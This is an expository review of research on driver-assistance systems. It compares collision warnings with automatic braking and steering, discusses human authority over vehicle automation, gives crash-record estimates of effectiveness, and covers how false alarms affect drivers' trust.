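In the experiment described in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006), ten students who drove regularly, eight men and two women aged 21 to 24, used a moving simulator built by Honda. They drove at about 80 km/h in the left lane of a circular expressway, which in Japan is the slower lane. Every three seconds they heard a simple sum and had to answer aloud, a task meant to weaken their ability to anticipate traffic. From time to time, roadworks closed one of the two lanes.

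The roadworks created two kinds of danger. In some places the driver's own lane was closed, and a faster car was coming up in the passing lane, hidden in the driver's blind spot. In others the passing lane was closed, and a fast car cut in ahead of the driver and then braked sharply behind a slower one. Each driver met each danger twice under each of three conditions:

- no aid;
- an audible warning when a collision became likely;
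- an automatic action, in which the system either cancelled the driver's steering and kept the car in its lane, or applied the brakes.

| Danger | Collisions with no aid | With a warning | With an automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver moves towards a car in the blind spot | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 (steering cancelled) |
| Another car cuts in and brakes | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 (brakes applied) |

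When drivers were about to change lanes, both aids significantly reduced collisions. When another car cut in, only automatic braking had a statistically significant effect. The experiment had too few drivers to show whether warnings or actions prevent more crashes. Everyone drove without an aid first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

After each condition, the drivers rated the aid's effectiveness and acceptability on ten-point scales. They rated automatic braking and the warning about equally on both. They considered the steering block, which used the same sensors and software, about as effective as the warning but significantly less acceptable (p = 0.018).

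That result rules out the simple explanation that drivers object to any machine that takes over, but at least two others remain. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) concluded in *Support by Warning or by Action* that drivers accept an action the system starts by itself as long as it cannot cause an "automation surprise", meaning behavior that the driver does not expect or understand. When a car cuts in and brakes, the driver can see it and immediately understand the automatic braking, but a driver who has not seen a car in the blind spot only feels that the wheel will not turn.

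Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, offer a different explanation for the same pattern. They suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, as automatic braking does, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want, as the steering block does.

The experiment cannot show whether drivers objected to being surprised or to being prohibited from acting, because the intervention that blocked them also surprised them. A fairer test would show drivers the hidden car on a screen just before blocking the wheel. Acceptance should rise if surprise was the problem and stay low if prohibition was. The answer matters for lane departure prevention (LDP), which usually corrects a drift the driver did not intend. If drivers mainly resist prohibition, they should welcome LDP when they drift and resent it when they cross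 a line on purpose without signalling.

There are two further reasons to treat these ratings with caution. The steering block did not prevent every collision, and drivers who crashed anyway had good reason to rate it lower. The simulated system also never misjudged the traffic or the driver, so the ratings show how people feel about an action that is always justified.

### Resisting the driver, or prompting the hands

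A system can also resist the driver without taking over completely. Inagaki and Sheridan call a block that the driver cannot override "hard protection". In "soft protection", the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by using more force. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, notes that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection even though it may not stop every mistake.

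Soft protection partly shares the weakness of a warning, because its success also depends on how the driver interprets it. In *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) compared soft protection with an audible warning in a simulator. Both helped, but warnings sometimes failed to keep drivers safe, and soft protection could be less effective when drivers reasoned incorrectly under uncertainty. For example, a driver who sees no reason for the stiff steering wheel may decide that the system is wrong and turn the wheel anyway.

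In *Lateral control assistance for car drivers* (2007), Jordan Navarro and colleagues studied "motor priming", small pulses that push the steering wheel towards the centre of the lane but are too weak to correct the car's path. Motor priming counts as a warning because the car still drifts if the driver does nothing, but unlike a beep, it starts the driver's hands on the right movement.

The researchers briefly blocked the view of 20 drivers and recorded how they steered back afterwards. They compared five devices: a sound from one side, an ordinary vibration of the wheel, motor priming, and the sound combined with either of the other two. All five improved steering, and motor priming improved it most. Adding the sound did not help further. The researchers had expected this because they thought a warning helps drivers understand the situation, while motor priming also helps them begin to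 act.

In their theory, the gain comes at a later step than the one that mattered most on NHTSA's track. Drivers there lost most of their time before they looked up, and the type of alert made no clear difference after that. Drivers whose view has just returned are already looking ahead and mainly have to choose a movement and start it. A prompt to the hands can save time at that point, but it might help less when someone is still reading numbers beside the passenger seat.

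Motor priming, a push too weak to steer the car, worked best, but Navarro and colleagues found in a follow-up experiment that drivers generally preferred the sound. Combining the two was a good compromise. Even such a weak push can put drivers off, which suggests that acceptance starts to fall before a system takes any real control.

### The case for letting the machine act first

Inagaki and Sheridan use probability to argue that a car should sometimes act without waiting for its driver. Their first premise is that even well-intentioned drivers can fail. A distracted driver may not notice that the car ahead is braking, and a driver who understands the situation perfectly may have too little time to act.

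Their second premise is that a warning adds one more thing that can go wrong. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. In simplified notation:

Chance that a warning prevents the crash = d × n × r

Chance that automatic braking prevents it = d × n

Here d is the probability that the system detects the danger, n is the probability that it detects the driver's failure to brake, and r is the probability that the driver reacts properly to the warning. Since r is at most 1, automatic braking always does at least as well as a warning.

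The size of the advantage depends on r. On NHTSA's track, 17 of the 48 drivers with a beep or belt alert avoided the crash, so r was about 0.35. If d were 0.95 and n were 0.99 (invented figures), automatic braking would prevent 94% of such crashes and a warning 33%. In the Tsukuba simulator, warnings reduced collisions with the car that cut in from seven to two, which suggests an r of about 0.7. With the same d, a warning would then prevent about 67%.

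The formula for automatic braking assumes that braking always prevents the crash once it starts. In practice, AEB can start too late to avoid contact, as in the queue example. A complete formula would multiply d × n by the probability that the action succeeds, and automatic action would then prevent more crashes only if that probability were higher than r. The lane-change results suggest that it may not be, since three collisions still occurred with the steering block and only one with the warning, although the difference is too small to show which works better.

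The third premise is that the machine's judgement may be wrong. Needless beeps and needless braking are equally likely, because both happen when a system mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, but needless braking can cause a rear-end crash. A system can make fewer such errors by waiting for more information. However, a late warning leaves the driver less time to react, while automatic braking needs only enough distance to slow the car.

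An intervention can be less intrusive than a warning. Suppose a system wrongly infers from a driver's glances at the mirror that the driver is about to change lanes, just as a faster car approaches. A warning would annoy the driver for no reason, but the driver would probably not notice a silent block on the steering, which can be felt only when turning the wheel towards the other lane. This advantage disappears if the system also sounds an alert when it blocks the steering.

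Inagaki and Sheridan conclude from these premises that letting the machine take control for a moment may be indispensable for safety. Their equations show only that automatic action prevents more crashes if it works as intended. Whether it also does less harm overall depends on how often the system acts needlessly and how bad the results are. Those two factors also determine how certain the danger should be before a system brakes. Inagaki and Sheridan describe these harms but do not quantify them. Their case is therefore strongest where r is low and the sensors are reliable, as with a distracted driver approaching a stationary car in clear view.

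### Whether the driver must have the final say

The main objection to letting a car intervene comes from human-centered automation, a principle developed largely in aviation, which holds that the person must keep final authority over the machine. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic similarly requires that every driver "shall in all circumstances have his vehicle under control". There are good reasons for the principle, since sensors can misread a situation that the driver understands, and it seems unfair to hold drivers responsible for something they did not decide. A warning fully respects the principle because the driver decides what to do about it, but a car that brakes by itself does not.

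A Japanese national project on safer vehicles, which started in 1991, adopted guidelines under which the driver should always be in charge and able to override the system. Inagaki reports that officials remained wary of systems that could replace the driver, because they feared that drivers would stop paying attention if the car did every emergency maneuver for them. Makers therefore presented automatic braking as a way to reduce the damage from a collision, not to avoid one.

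Inagaki doubts that drivers will rely too much on automatic emergency braking. The system works for only a few seconds, so a driver who relied on it would risk their life and gain almost no free time. But a driver who expects the car to brake in an emergency could look at a phone for much longer than that beforehand. Muhrer, Reinprecht and Vollrath tested in 2012 whether drivers do this.

Inagaki and Sheridan reply more broadly that authority makes sense only where a person can use it. It would be unreasonable to blame a driver who had half a second to prevent a crash just because they were formally in command, and equally odd to build a machine that detects the danger but does nothing without a command. They therefore treat the principle of human authority as correct in some circumstances and not in others. The students' ratings in the Tsukuba simulator were consistent with this view, since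 they accepted braking that made up for their own failure to brake.

As a compromise, Inagaki and Sheridan suggest letting the machine start an action and the driver take back control. That works better for steering than for emergency braking. Inagaki himself considers it unrealistic to expect a driver to judge emergency braking and stop it within a few seconds. With AEB, drivers exercise most of their authority before the emergency, when they decide whether to leave the system on.

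## Crashes prevented by warnings alone and by intervention

On NHTSA's test track, about a third of the distracted drivers who got a beep or a belt alert avoided the crash. Crash records can show how well warnings work on ordinary roads, where most drivers are less distracted, and how many more crashes automatic braking prevents.

### Estimating crashes that never happened

A crash that a system prevents leaves no record. Researchers therefore compare cars with the system to cars without it, and try to allow for every other difference between the cars and their drivers.

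*Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crashes per insured vehicle year (one car insured for one year) in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. It compared cars that had forward collision warning (FCW), with or without automatic emergency braking (AEB), with cars of the same model whose buyers had not chosen the option. Comparing cars of the same model removes differences in size and structure, but buyers who pay extra for safety equipment may already be more careful drivers.

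Cicchino's later study of lane departure warning (LDW) gives an idea of how large this bias can be. In a simple comparison, cars with LDW had 18% fewer relevant crashes, according to IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017). When she controlled for age, gender, insurance risk and other factors, the reduction fell to 11%. The simple comparison also gave an 86% reduction in fatal crashes, but that figure deserves little weight because there were too few fatal crashes to apply the same controls.

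The other common design, called quasi-induced exposure, needs only crash data. It compares target crashes, which the system should prevent, with control crashes, which it should not affect. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a group of carmakers and NHTSA, uses this design. According to NHTSA's *PARTS* page, the US Department of Transportation pays for the partnership and the non-profit MITRE Corporation does the analysis, but all members must agree to every decision. Carmakers therefore help decide which questions PARTS studies about their own products. In return, they supply factory records of which systems each car has.

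For front systems, the target crash is hitting the vehicle ahead, and the control crash is being hit from behind. The number of control crashes stands in for how much the cars drive in traffic. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) defines effectiveness as follows:

Effectiveness = 1 − (target ÷ control crashes, equipped cars) ÷ (target ÷ control crashes, unequipped cars)

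In that study, 115,248 cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead and 364,432 were hit from behind. For cars without AEB, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350. The ratio of the first number to the second is therefore 58% lower with AEB (0.316) than without it (0.756). The study's own estimate is 49%, because it also adjusts for the driver, the road, the weather and the car, which account for the other nine points or so.

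This design gives a wrong estimate if the system changes the number of control crashes. If AEB made cars brake so abruptly that other vehicles hit them from behind 5% more often, a true reduction of 46% would look like 49%. *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022), the first study from the PARTS partnership, repeated the analysis with angled crashes at intersections as the control and generally got similar results, so this error is probably small.

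AEB's effect is hard to separate from that of model year, because newer cars crash less often anyway and few of them lack AEB for comparison. For model years from 2020, PARTS subtracts an estimated model-year effect, assuming that the 2015–2019 trend continued. If it did not, the estimates for the newest cars are wrong. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment* also measures exposure directly, using the mileage of individual vehicles from onboard data and dealers' records.

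None of these study designs records whether the system was on when the crash happened. They also miss many minor crashes that nobody reports to the police. But the estimates already include the effect of any change in how people drive with the systems, which Maheshri, Winston and Wu studied in 2026.

### The estimates side by side

The table shows the estimated reduction in relevant crashes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. IIHS's news releases give only central estimates, as does the 2022 PARTS summary for all rear-end crashes. The 2025 rows come from PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), and their last column counts only moderate or worse injuries. PARTS calls lane departure prevention (LDP) "lane keeping assistance".

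| System | Source | Crash years | All relevant crashes | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCW alone | Cicchino | 2010–2014 | 27% | 20% |
| FCW alone | PARTS, 2022 | 2016–2021 | 16% | 19% (13 to 25) |
| Low-speed AEB without a warning | Cicchino | 2010–2014 | 43% | 45% |
| FCW and AEB | Cicchino | 2010–2014 | 50% | 56% |
| FCW and AEB | PARTS, 2022 | 2016–2021 | 49% | 53% (51 to 54) |
| FCW and AEB | PARTS, 2025 | 2016–2023 | 49% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55% (54 to 57) |
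| LDW alone | Cicchino, in IIHS | 2009–2015 | 11% | 21% |
| LDW, Volvo cars in Sweden | IIHS | – | – | 53% |
| LDW, US truck fleets | IIHS | published 2015 | nearly half | – |
| LDW alone | PARTS, 2022 | 2016–2021 | 3% (−2 to 8) | 5%, not significant |
| LDW alone | PARTS, 2025 | 2016–2023 | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) |
| LDW and LDP | PARTS, 2022 | 2016–2021 | 8% (5 to 12) | 7% |
| LDW and LDP | PARTS, 2025 | 2016–2023 | 5% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9% (5.1 to 13.2) |
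| LDW, LDP and lane centering | PARTS, 2025 | 2016–2023 | 4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 11% (4.9 to 15.9) |

### Rear-end crashes

Warnings alone prevent some rear-end crashes, and systems that also brake automatically prevent two to three times as many. Cicchino and PARTS used different designs and mostly different years, yet their estimates for FCW with AEB are almost identical. PARTS lists Leslie and colleagues' 2021 study of General Motors cars among earlier studies that agree with its 49% figure.

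The two sources' estimates differ more for FCW alone, at 27% and 16%. Cicchino's estimates can change with the choice of cars. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), an early version of her analysis put the effect of automatic braking at about 40%, and adding one more carmaker and another year of data from some states raised it to 50%. The estimates for FCW alone are closer for injury crashes, at 20% and 19%. These may be the better figures to compare, because police reports probably cover injury crashes more completely than minor ones.

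The low-speed AEB that Cicchino studied braked without first warning the driver. It worked only up to 19 mph, but cars with it had 43% fewer rear-end crashes. This suggests that braking can prevent many crashes without a warning. It doesn't prove that a warning adds little, because Cicchino's estimates for the different systems come from different sets of cars.

The evidence is weaker for the most serious crashes. PARTS estimated in 2022 that FCW with AEB reduced crashes with a serious or fatal injury by 42% (33 to 50), and FCW alone by 21% (−7 to 41). The interval for FCW alone is so wide that the warning could have prevented none of these crashes or nearly as many as FCW with AEB.

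AEB also works better in some conditions than in others. In the 2022 study, the reduction was 50% on straight roads but 34% on curves, and 34% for drivers aged 75 and over. FCW alone showed no such differences, but far fewer cars had it, so the study could easily have missed them. In the newest report, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), cars with AEB made up an unusually large share of the cars that hit another vehicle from behind on curves, on wintry roads and with older drivers. This probably means AEB helps less in those conditions rather than that it causes crashes, but the report compares shares of equipped cars and does not measure effectiveness.

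PARTS no longer estimates the effect of FCW alone because so few newer models have a warning without braking. Its 2022 figures are therefore its most recent direct comparison of FCW alone and FCW with braking.

### Lane departures

The lane systems have much smaller effects. PARTS found no statistically significant reduction in crashes for LDW alone, and reductions of less than 10% for cars that also steer. Cox and colleagues put the effect of LDW at 3% to 11% and describe the effect of LDP as slightly larger, citing earlier American research that includes Leslie and colleagues and two papers by Dean and Riexinger. Klingegård and Larsson, in *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*, cite a study in which cars with lane keeping were 9% less likely to run off the road, with no significant effect on head-on crashes or on sideswipes between cars going the same way.

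PARTS's January 2025 study is weak evidence that steering prevents more crashes than warnings alone. After adjustment, the estimated reductions are 2% for lane departure warning alone, 5% for warning with lane departure prevention, and 4% with lane centering added. The gap between warning and steering is about three points, and the confidence intervals overlap. The unadjusted crash counts work out to reductions of 8%, 32% and 40%, but cars that steer are newer on average, and newer cars run off the road less often for many other reasons.

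The effects may be this small partly because of which crashes were counted. PARTS counted only crashes in which a single vehicle left the road, because it could not tell from its data which of two colliding cars had left its lane. Its count therefore includes crashes that no lane system could have prevented, such as a car skidding off an icy bend. Cicchino also included sideswipes and head-on crashes, which may be one reason she found a larger effect for LDW.

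Insurance claims have not shown a benefit from lane departure warning (LDW). Claims don't record the type of crash, and carmakers often sell LDW together with front crash prevention, so analysts usually cannot separate the effects of the two. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses claims for American insurers, found no benefit even on the few models that offered LDW separately.

The Swedish and truck results are much more favourable, with 53% fewer relevant injury crashes in Volvo cars and nearly half as many relevant crashes in truck fleets. IIHS suggests that American car drivers benefit less because many of them turn lane departure warning off.

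### Correcting for systems that drivers switch off

A system that is off cannot prevent a crash, so an average over all equipped cars understates what it does when it is on. If s is the share of equipped cars with the system on, and e is the reduction in those cars, then:

Reduction across all equipped cars = s × e

Cox and colleagues report that lane systems were switched on in 51% of cars observed in the Washington area in 2016. Cicchino estimates that the systems reduced crashes by 11%, so e, the reduction when a system is on, is 0.11 ÷ 0.51, or about 22%. The same calculation gives 41% for injury crashes, which she estimates fell by 21%.

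This correction holds only if the 51% share applies to the cars in Cicchino's study, although the crashes she studied happened between 2009 and 2015 and some of the cars in the 2016 count also had LDP. It also requires that the setting observers found matches the one used in normal driving, and that drivers who switch LDW off are as likely to leave their lane and crash as those who keep it on.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. If, without LDW, drivers who switch it off would crash 1.5 times as often as drivers who leave it on, those who leave it on would account for only 41% of the crashes, and LDW would have to prevent 27% of theirs to reduce crashes by 11% overall. If drivers who switch it off would crash only two-thirds as often, LDW would have to prevent 18% of the crashes among those who leave it on. Making LDW permanent might not benefit everyone equally, since drivers who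 find it annoying enough to switch off might also ignore it.

Cicchino estimated that her results would match the Swedish and truck studies if drivers had always left LDW on. Correcting for LDW being on in only 51% of the cars raises the injury crash reduction to 41%, fairly close to the Swedish 53%. But the other corrected figure, 22%, is still far from the reduction of nearly half in trucks. The correction would raise it to half only if LDW had been on in just 22% of the cars. Researchers also don't know how often LDW was on in the Swedish cars or the trucks, so those results may need correcting too.

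Even if it is always on, lane departure warning (LDW) cannot prevent every crash in which a car drifts out of its lane. IIHS researchers examined 631 such crashes and found that 34% of the drivers were physically incapacitated. If none of those drivers could respond to a warning, LDW could prevent at most 66% of these crashes. A loud warning might wake some sleeping drivers, so the real limit is probably a little higher.

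Drivers switching the systems off explains little of the difference between FCW and AEB. Front systems were on in 93% of cars in 2016, and correcting for those switched off raises the crash reduction from 49% to 53% for FCW with AEB, and from 16% to 17% for FCW alone.

Drivers switching systems off could explain more of the difference between LDW and LDP. In 2016, cars with LDP were 35% more likely than cars with LDW to have their lane system on. If LDP were no better than LDW when on, that difference in use would raise a measured reduction in crashes from 2% or 3% to about 3% or 4%. PARTS measured reductions of 5% and 8% for LDP, so the steering itself may also prevent some crashes. But switching off cannot explain why LDP prevents so few crashes overall. Even if only 51% of drivers had it on, a measured reduction of 5% would rise to just 10% if every driver did.

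### What the gap reveals about unheeded warnings

The earlier formula gives a warning's chance of preventing a crash as automatic braking's chance multiplied by r, the probability that the driver responds properly. Dividing the effect of FCW alone by the effect of FCW with AEB therefore gives a rough estimate of r on real roads. For all rear-end crashes, the estimate is 0.33 with PARTS's figures and 0.54 with Cicchino's. For injury crashes, both sources give 0.36, almost the same as the 0.35 from NHTSA's track tests. The agreement is partly luck, because the track drivers were heavily distracted, while the drivers in the crash records varied in how distracted they were.

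An r of 0.36 means that for every 100 injury crashes that a car with both systems prevents, a warning alone would prevent about 36. In most of the other 64, the driver probably got a warning that was not enough. Some of these drivers would have missed it, and others would have braked too late or too gently. AEB can also prevent injuries in a crash by slowing the car. The ratio therefore does not measure the share of warnings that drivers ignore. Crash data also exclude warnings that no crash follows, which are far more common.

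Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) also tend to be newer than cars with only forward collision warning (FCW) and may have better sensors, but this cannot explain most of the difference in crash reductions. PARTS found that AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 46% even in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, compared with 16% for FCW alone in cars from 2015 to 2020.

The effect of braking alone is harder to estimate because every car with AEB in the PARTS studies also had FCW. Subtracting 16% from 49% would give that effect only if the warning and the braking prevented entirely separate crashes. The two sets of crashes clearly overlap, since AEB alone would often have prevented a crash that the driver avoided by braking at the warning. Drivers may also respond differently to the same warning if they know that the car will brake for them, so r may differ between cars with AEB and cars with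 only a warning.

For lane systems, PARTS estimates reductions of 2% with warnings alone against 5% with intervention, and 3% against 8%, a ratio of about 0.4 in both cases. But both intervals for LDW include zero, so the data are also consistent with lane warnings preventing no crashes.

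## False alarms and trust in warnings

Crash records suggest that a collision warning alone prevents only about a third as many injury crashes as a warning with automatic braking. One possible reason is that drivers have learned to expect little from the warning because most earlier alarms did not matter. Better sensors can only partly solve this, because real threats are so rare that even a very accurate system gives most of its warnings when there is no collision to prevent.

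### Why most warnings are needless

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, pointed out that a system can detect nearly every threat and seldom give a false alarm, yet only a small proportion of its alarms will signal a true collision. The chance that a given warning is real follows from Bayes' theorem:

Chance that a warning is real = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

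Here p is the share of situations that contain a real threat, h is the share of threats that trigger a warning, and f is the share of harmless situations that trigger one.

Suppose that one situation in 10,000 is a real threat, and that the system warns of 99% of threats and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless situations. In a million situations, it would warn of 99 of the 100 threats and give about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 1,099 warnings, or 9%, would be real. The table shows how that share changes when one of the numbers changes.

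| System | Real warnings per million situations | Needless warnings | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Detects every threat | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Half the false-alarm rate | 99 | 500 | 17% |
| A tenth of the false-alarm rate | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Threats ten times as common | 990 | 999 | 50% |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, while better detection makes little difference. Designers can reduce false alarms with the same sensors by requiring stronger evidence before the alarm sounds, but the system then misses more threats. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this trade-off, usually assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for threats and one for harmless situations. On that assumption, cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its original level would lower detection from 99% to about 95.5%,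 so the system would miss four or five threats in every 100 instead of one.

A warning that is real 9% of the time is still useful, because the chance of danger rises from 1 in 10,000 before the alarm to 1 in 11 after it. System B in the earlier table had the same odds, and a sensible driver still needed little further evidence before braking. But drivers judge a system mainly by their own experience, and at this rate the first ten warnings would all be false for 39% of drivers.

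The rate of false alarms on real roads depends on what counts as a threat. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, cite a field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning system switched on. The system gave about one warning per 100 miles, including 0.45 false alarms, so slightly more than half of the warnings were for some real hazard. That share would be far lower if only crashes that would otherwise have happened counted as threats. Lees and Lee also cite computer simulations of four common pre-crash scenarios, in which false-alarm rates ranged from 14.5% to 74.6%, depending on the scenario and the algorithm.

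### Alarms that drivers can explain

Lees and Lee argue that drivers distinguish between kinds of warnings given without a threat, which signal detection theory treats as the same error. Lees and Lee sort alarms by whether the designers intended the system to warn in that situation, whether the driver can tell why it did, and whether the warning was useful. Of the eight possible combinations, four matter most here.

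| Kind of alarm | Intended by designers | Driver can tell why | Useful | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes | The car ahead brakes while the driver is looking away |
| Unnecessary | Yes | Yes | No | The car ahead slows to turn off, and the driver has already seen it |
| Nuisance | No | Yes | No | A sign beside a bend sets off the alarm |
| False | No | No | No | Sensor noise sets off the alarm on an empty road |

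A miss is the opposite error, in which the system stays silent despite a threat.

If the car ahead slows to turn off, the same alarm is unnecessary for a driver who is watching that car and accurate for one who is reading a message. Researchers who work from road recordings often classify alarms by the traffic rather than by the driver's attention. In a study of heavy trucks, Svenson, Grove and colleagues called an activation false if there was no potential threat, advisory if there was a possible one, and imminent if there was an immediate conflict. The alarm for a roadside sign in the table would probably count as false in their scheme. Because studies classify alarms differently, their percentages of "false alarms" are hard to compare.

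Lees and Lee tested whether the distinction matters in a simulator study of 64 drivers aged 20 to 35. The drivers spent about 27 minutes on a city road with a 35 mph limit and encountered 17 events. Twelve were harmless, such as a parking car adjusting its position or the car ahead slowing gently to turn right. Four began in the same ways but became dangerous, and the driver had to brake or steer. In the last event, a parked car suddenly pulled out. Half of the drivers were also paid small amounts to search for phrases on a touchscreen.

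One group of 16 had no warning system. A second had an accurate system that sounded only for the five dangerous events. A third heard an alarm at all 17 events, 12 of which were harmless. The fourth also heard 17 alarms, but 12 of them came 100 metres before or after a harmless event, with nothing nearby to explain them. The last two systems were equally unreliable, with 29% of their alarms real.

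| | Accurate system | Unnecessary alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 5 of 5 | 5 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Needless alarms at which drivers braked | – | 82% | 35% |
| Average drop in speed at those alarms | – | 12 km/h | 1 km/h |
| Trust afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Drivers trusted the system with false alarms significantly less than the accurate system or the one with unnecessary alarms. The system with unnecessary alarms scored higher than the accurate one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unnecessary alarms therefore did no measurable harm to trust, but the experiment does not prove that they increased it.

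Their effect on compliance was clearer. As expected, drivers braked more often when there was a car to brake for. The groups also differed later, when the four events turned dangerous and all three systems gave the same correct warning. Drivers who had heard unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Those who had heard false alarms slowed down less and steered around the danger more often than drivers with the accurate system, much like drivers with no system.

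Lees and Lee explain this through the driver's understanding of the system. Drivers can learn what sets off an alarm when it sounds for a car edging out of a parking space, but not when it sounds on an empty stretch of road. A simpler explanation is that the unnecessary alarms gave drivers 12 rounds of practice at braking for the same kinds of scene that later became dangerous, since the harmless events were mild versions of the dangerous ones. An experiment to separate the two explanations would need dangerous events that looked nothing like the earlier ones. The final event came closest to this, and the type of system made no significant difference there, though drivers also had very little time to react.

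Among distracted drivers, all three groups with a system, including the one that got false alarms, released the accelerator sooner than the group without one. Loss of trust seems to have weakened drivers' response after they looked up more than it weakened the alarm's ability to make them look up. On NHTSA's test track, most of the delay came before drivers looked up, so an alarm that drivers distrust could still help someone who is looking away.

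The drive also had 17 alarms in about 16 miles, roughly a hundred times the rate in the field test. Having false alarms so close together probably exaggerates the loss of trust. It may also hide the annoyance that unnecessary alarms cause over months, a risk that Lees and Lee mention.

### How lasting the damage is

Other experiments have also found that false alarms make drivers slower to trust warnings and act on them. In *Alarm mistrust in automobiles* (2003), Bliss and Acton had 70 people drive a simulator with collision alarms that were 50%, 75% or 100% reliable. The alarms sounded from the console in the first experiment and from different directions in the second. Lees and Lee cite the study as evidence that drivers who have had false alarms may act only after confirming the danger for themselves. Doing so uses up some of the little time a distracted driver has to react.

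Trust does not recover as soon as the system works again. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002), in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, had eight employees of a Japanese car research institute complete 15 short drives behind another car, which braked hard once in each. The system gave false alarms only in drives 7 to 9. During those drives, trust fell and the drivers were slower to brake at the warning. The system worked faultlessly in the last six drives, but neither trust nor braking response returned to its earlier level. Six drives of about three minutes each are too few to show whether they would have recovered with more time.

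Unnecessary alarms appear to do less lasting harm. *Unnecessary Alarms in Driving* (Kaß, 2019), a doctoral thesis written at the carmaker Opel, reports that about half of all forward collision alarms in recordings of everyday driving were unnecessary, meaning that they were correct by the system's algorithm but drivers responded little or not at all. This count would also include alarms that drivers wrongly ignored. Checking each alarm against video of the traffic, as the MIT study of Tesla owners did, would be more reliable.

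Kaß used four simulator studies to find out why drivers' judgments of danger differ from warning systems' predictions. A conventional system predicts a collision from distances and speeds. Drivers also consider their own plans and what they expect others to do. A driver who is approaching a slow truck and about to overtake it knows that the conflict will disappear, but the time to collision (TTC) keeps falling until the car changes lanes. The driver therefore sees little danger and little need for help when the alarm sounds.

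Drivers in these studies accepted unnecessary alarms less than useful ones, but their acceptance of the whole system did not fall. They responded moderately to unnecessary alarms at first, and more weakly as the alarms were repeated. Kaß considers the effects fairly harmless overall. Still, because responses weaken with repetition, the benefit Lees and Lee found after half an hour of driving might fade over a year. Weaker braking is sensible if drivers have merely learned to recognize the overtaking situation, and becomes dangerous only if they also respond less to necessary alarms.

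### Alarms that suit one driver and irritate another

Whether an alarm is unnecessary also depends on how someone drives. Jamson, Lai and Carsten (2008), in *Potential benefits of an adaptive forward collision warning system*, compared a fixed warning with one adjusted to each driver's reaction time. Both used the same rule, which sounds the alarm when the gap to the car ahead is smaller than

v₁ × T + v₁² ÷ 2a − v₂² ÷ 2a

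where v₁ is the driver's own speed, v₂ the speed of the car ahead, a the braking that the rule assumes for both cars and T the assumed reaction time. If both cars travel at the same speed, the last two terms cancel out and only v₁ × T remains. Unlike a rule based on TTC alone, this one therefore warns drivers who simply follow too closely.

The fixed system used a T of 1.5 seconds, so at 50 mph it would sound an alarm at any gap below about 34 metres. A driver who habitually follows 1.2 seconds behind would hear it constantly. With a personal T of 1.0 second, the same driver would hear nothing until the car ahead began to slow down.

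The 45 participants drove with each system and with neither. They were told to follow the vehicle ahead as closely as they felt comfortable, as if in a great hurry. Both systems improved safety. Drivers who liked thrills and short gaps rated both systems lower than other drivers did, but they found the adjusted one less irritating and stressful. The other drivers had no preference between the two.

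The adjustment may cut unnecessary alarms but protect distracted drivers less. Jamson and colleagues measured reaction time from when the driver released the accelerator to when they pressed the brake, after repeated braking by the car ahead. That interval leaves out the time a driver needs to notice the danger. In the simulator, both systems reduced the likelihood of a crash among the close followers to a similar extent, so this drawback did not appear. But these drivers had been told to follow closely, which probably kept their eyes on the car ahead.

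Warning drivers earlier poses a similar dilemma. Abe and Richardson found that drivers trust early alarms more, but according to Jamson and colleagues, drivers are also more likely to interpret them as false. Both can be true, since the extra time helps a driver who notices the danger because of the alarm, while a driver who has already decided to brake learns nothing from it.

### Whether misses do a different kind of harm

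In theory, false alarms should lower compliance and leave reliance almost unchanged, while misses should do the reverse, as the earlier comparison of three invented systems showed. In practice, the two responses are only partly independent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Failures occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

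Misses did not reduce compliance. When the alarm sounded for a real failure, students with the miss-prone system responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect system (0.41 seconds). Students whose system gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds. That was slower than students without any alarm, who noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds.

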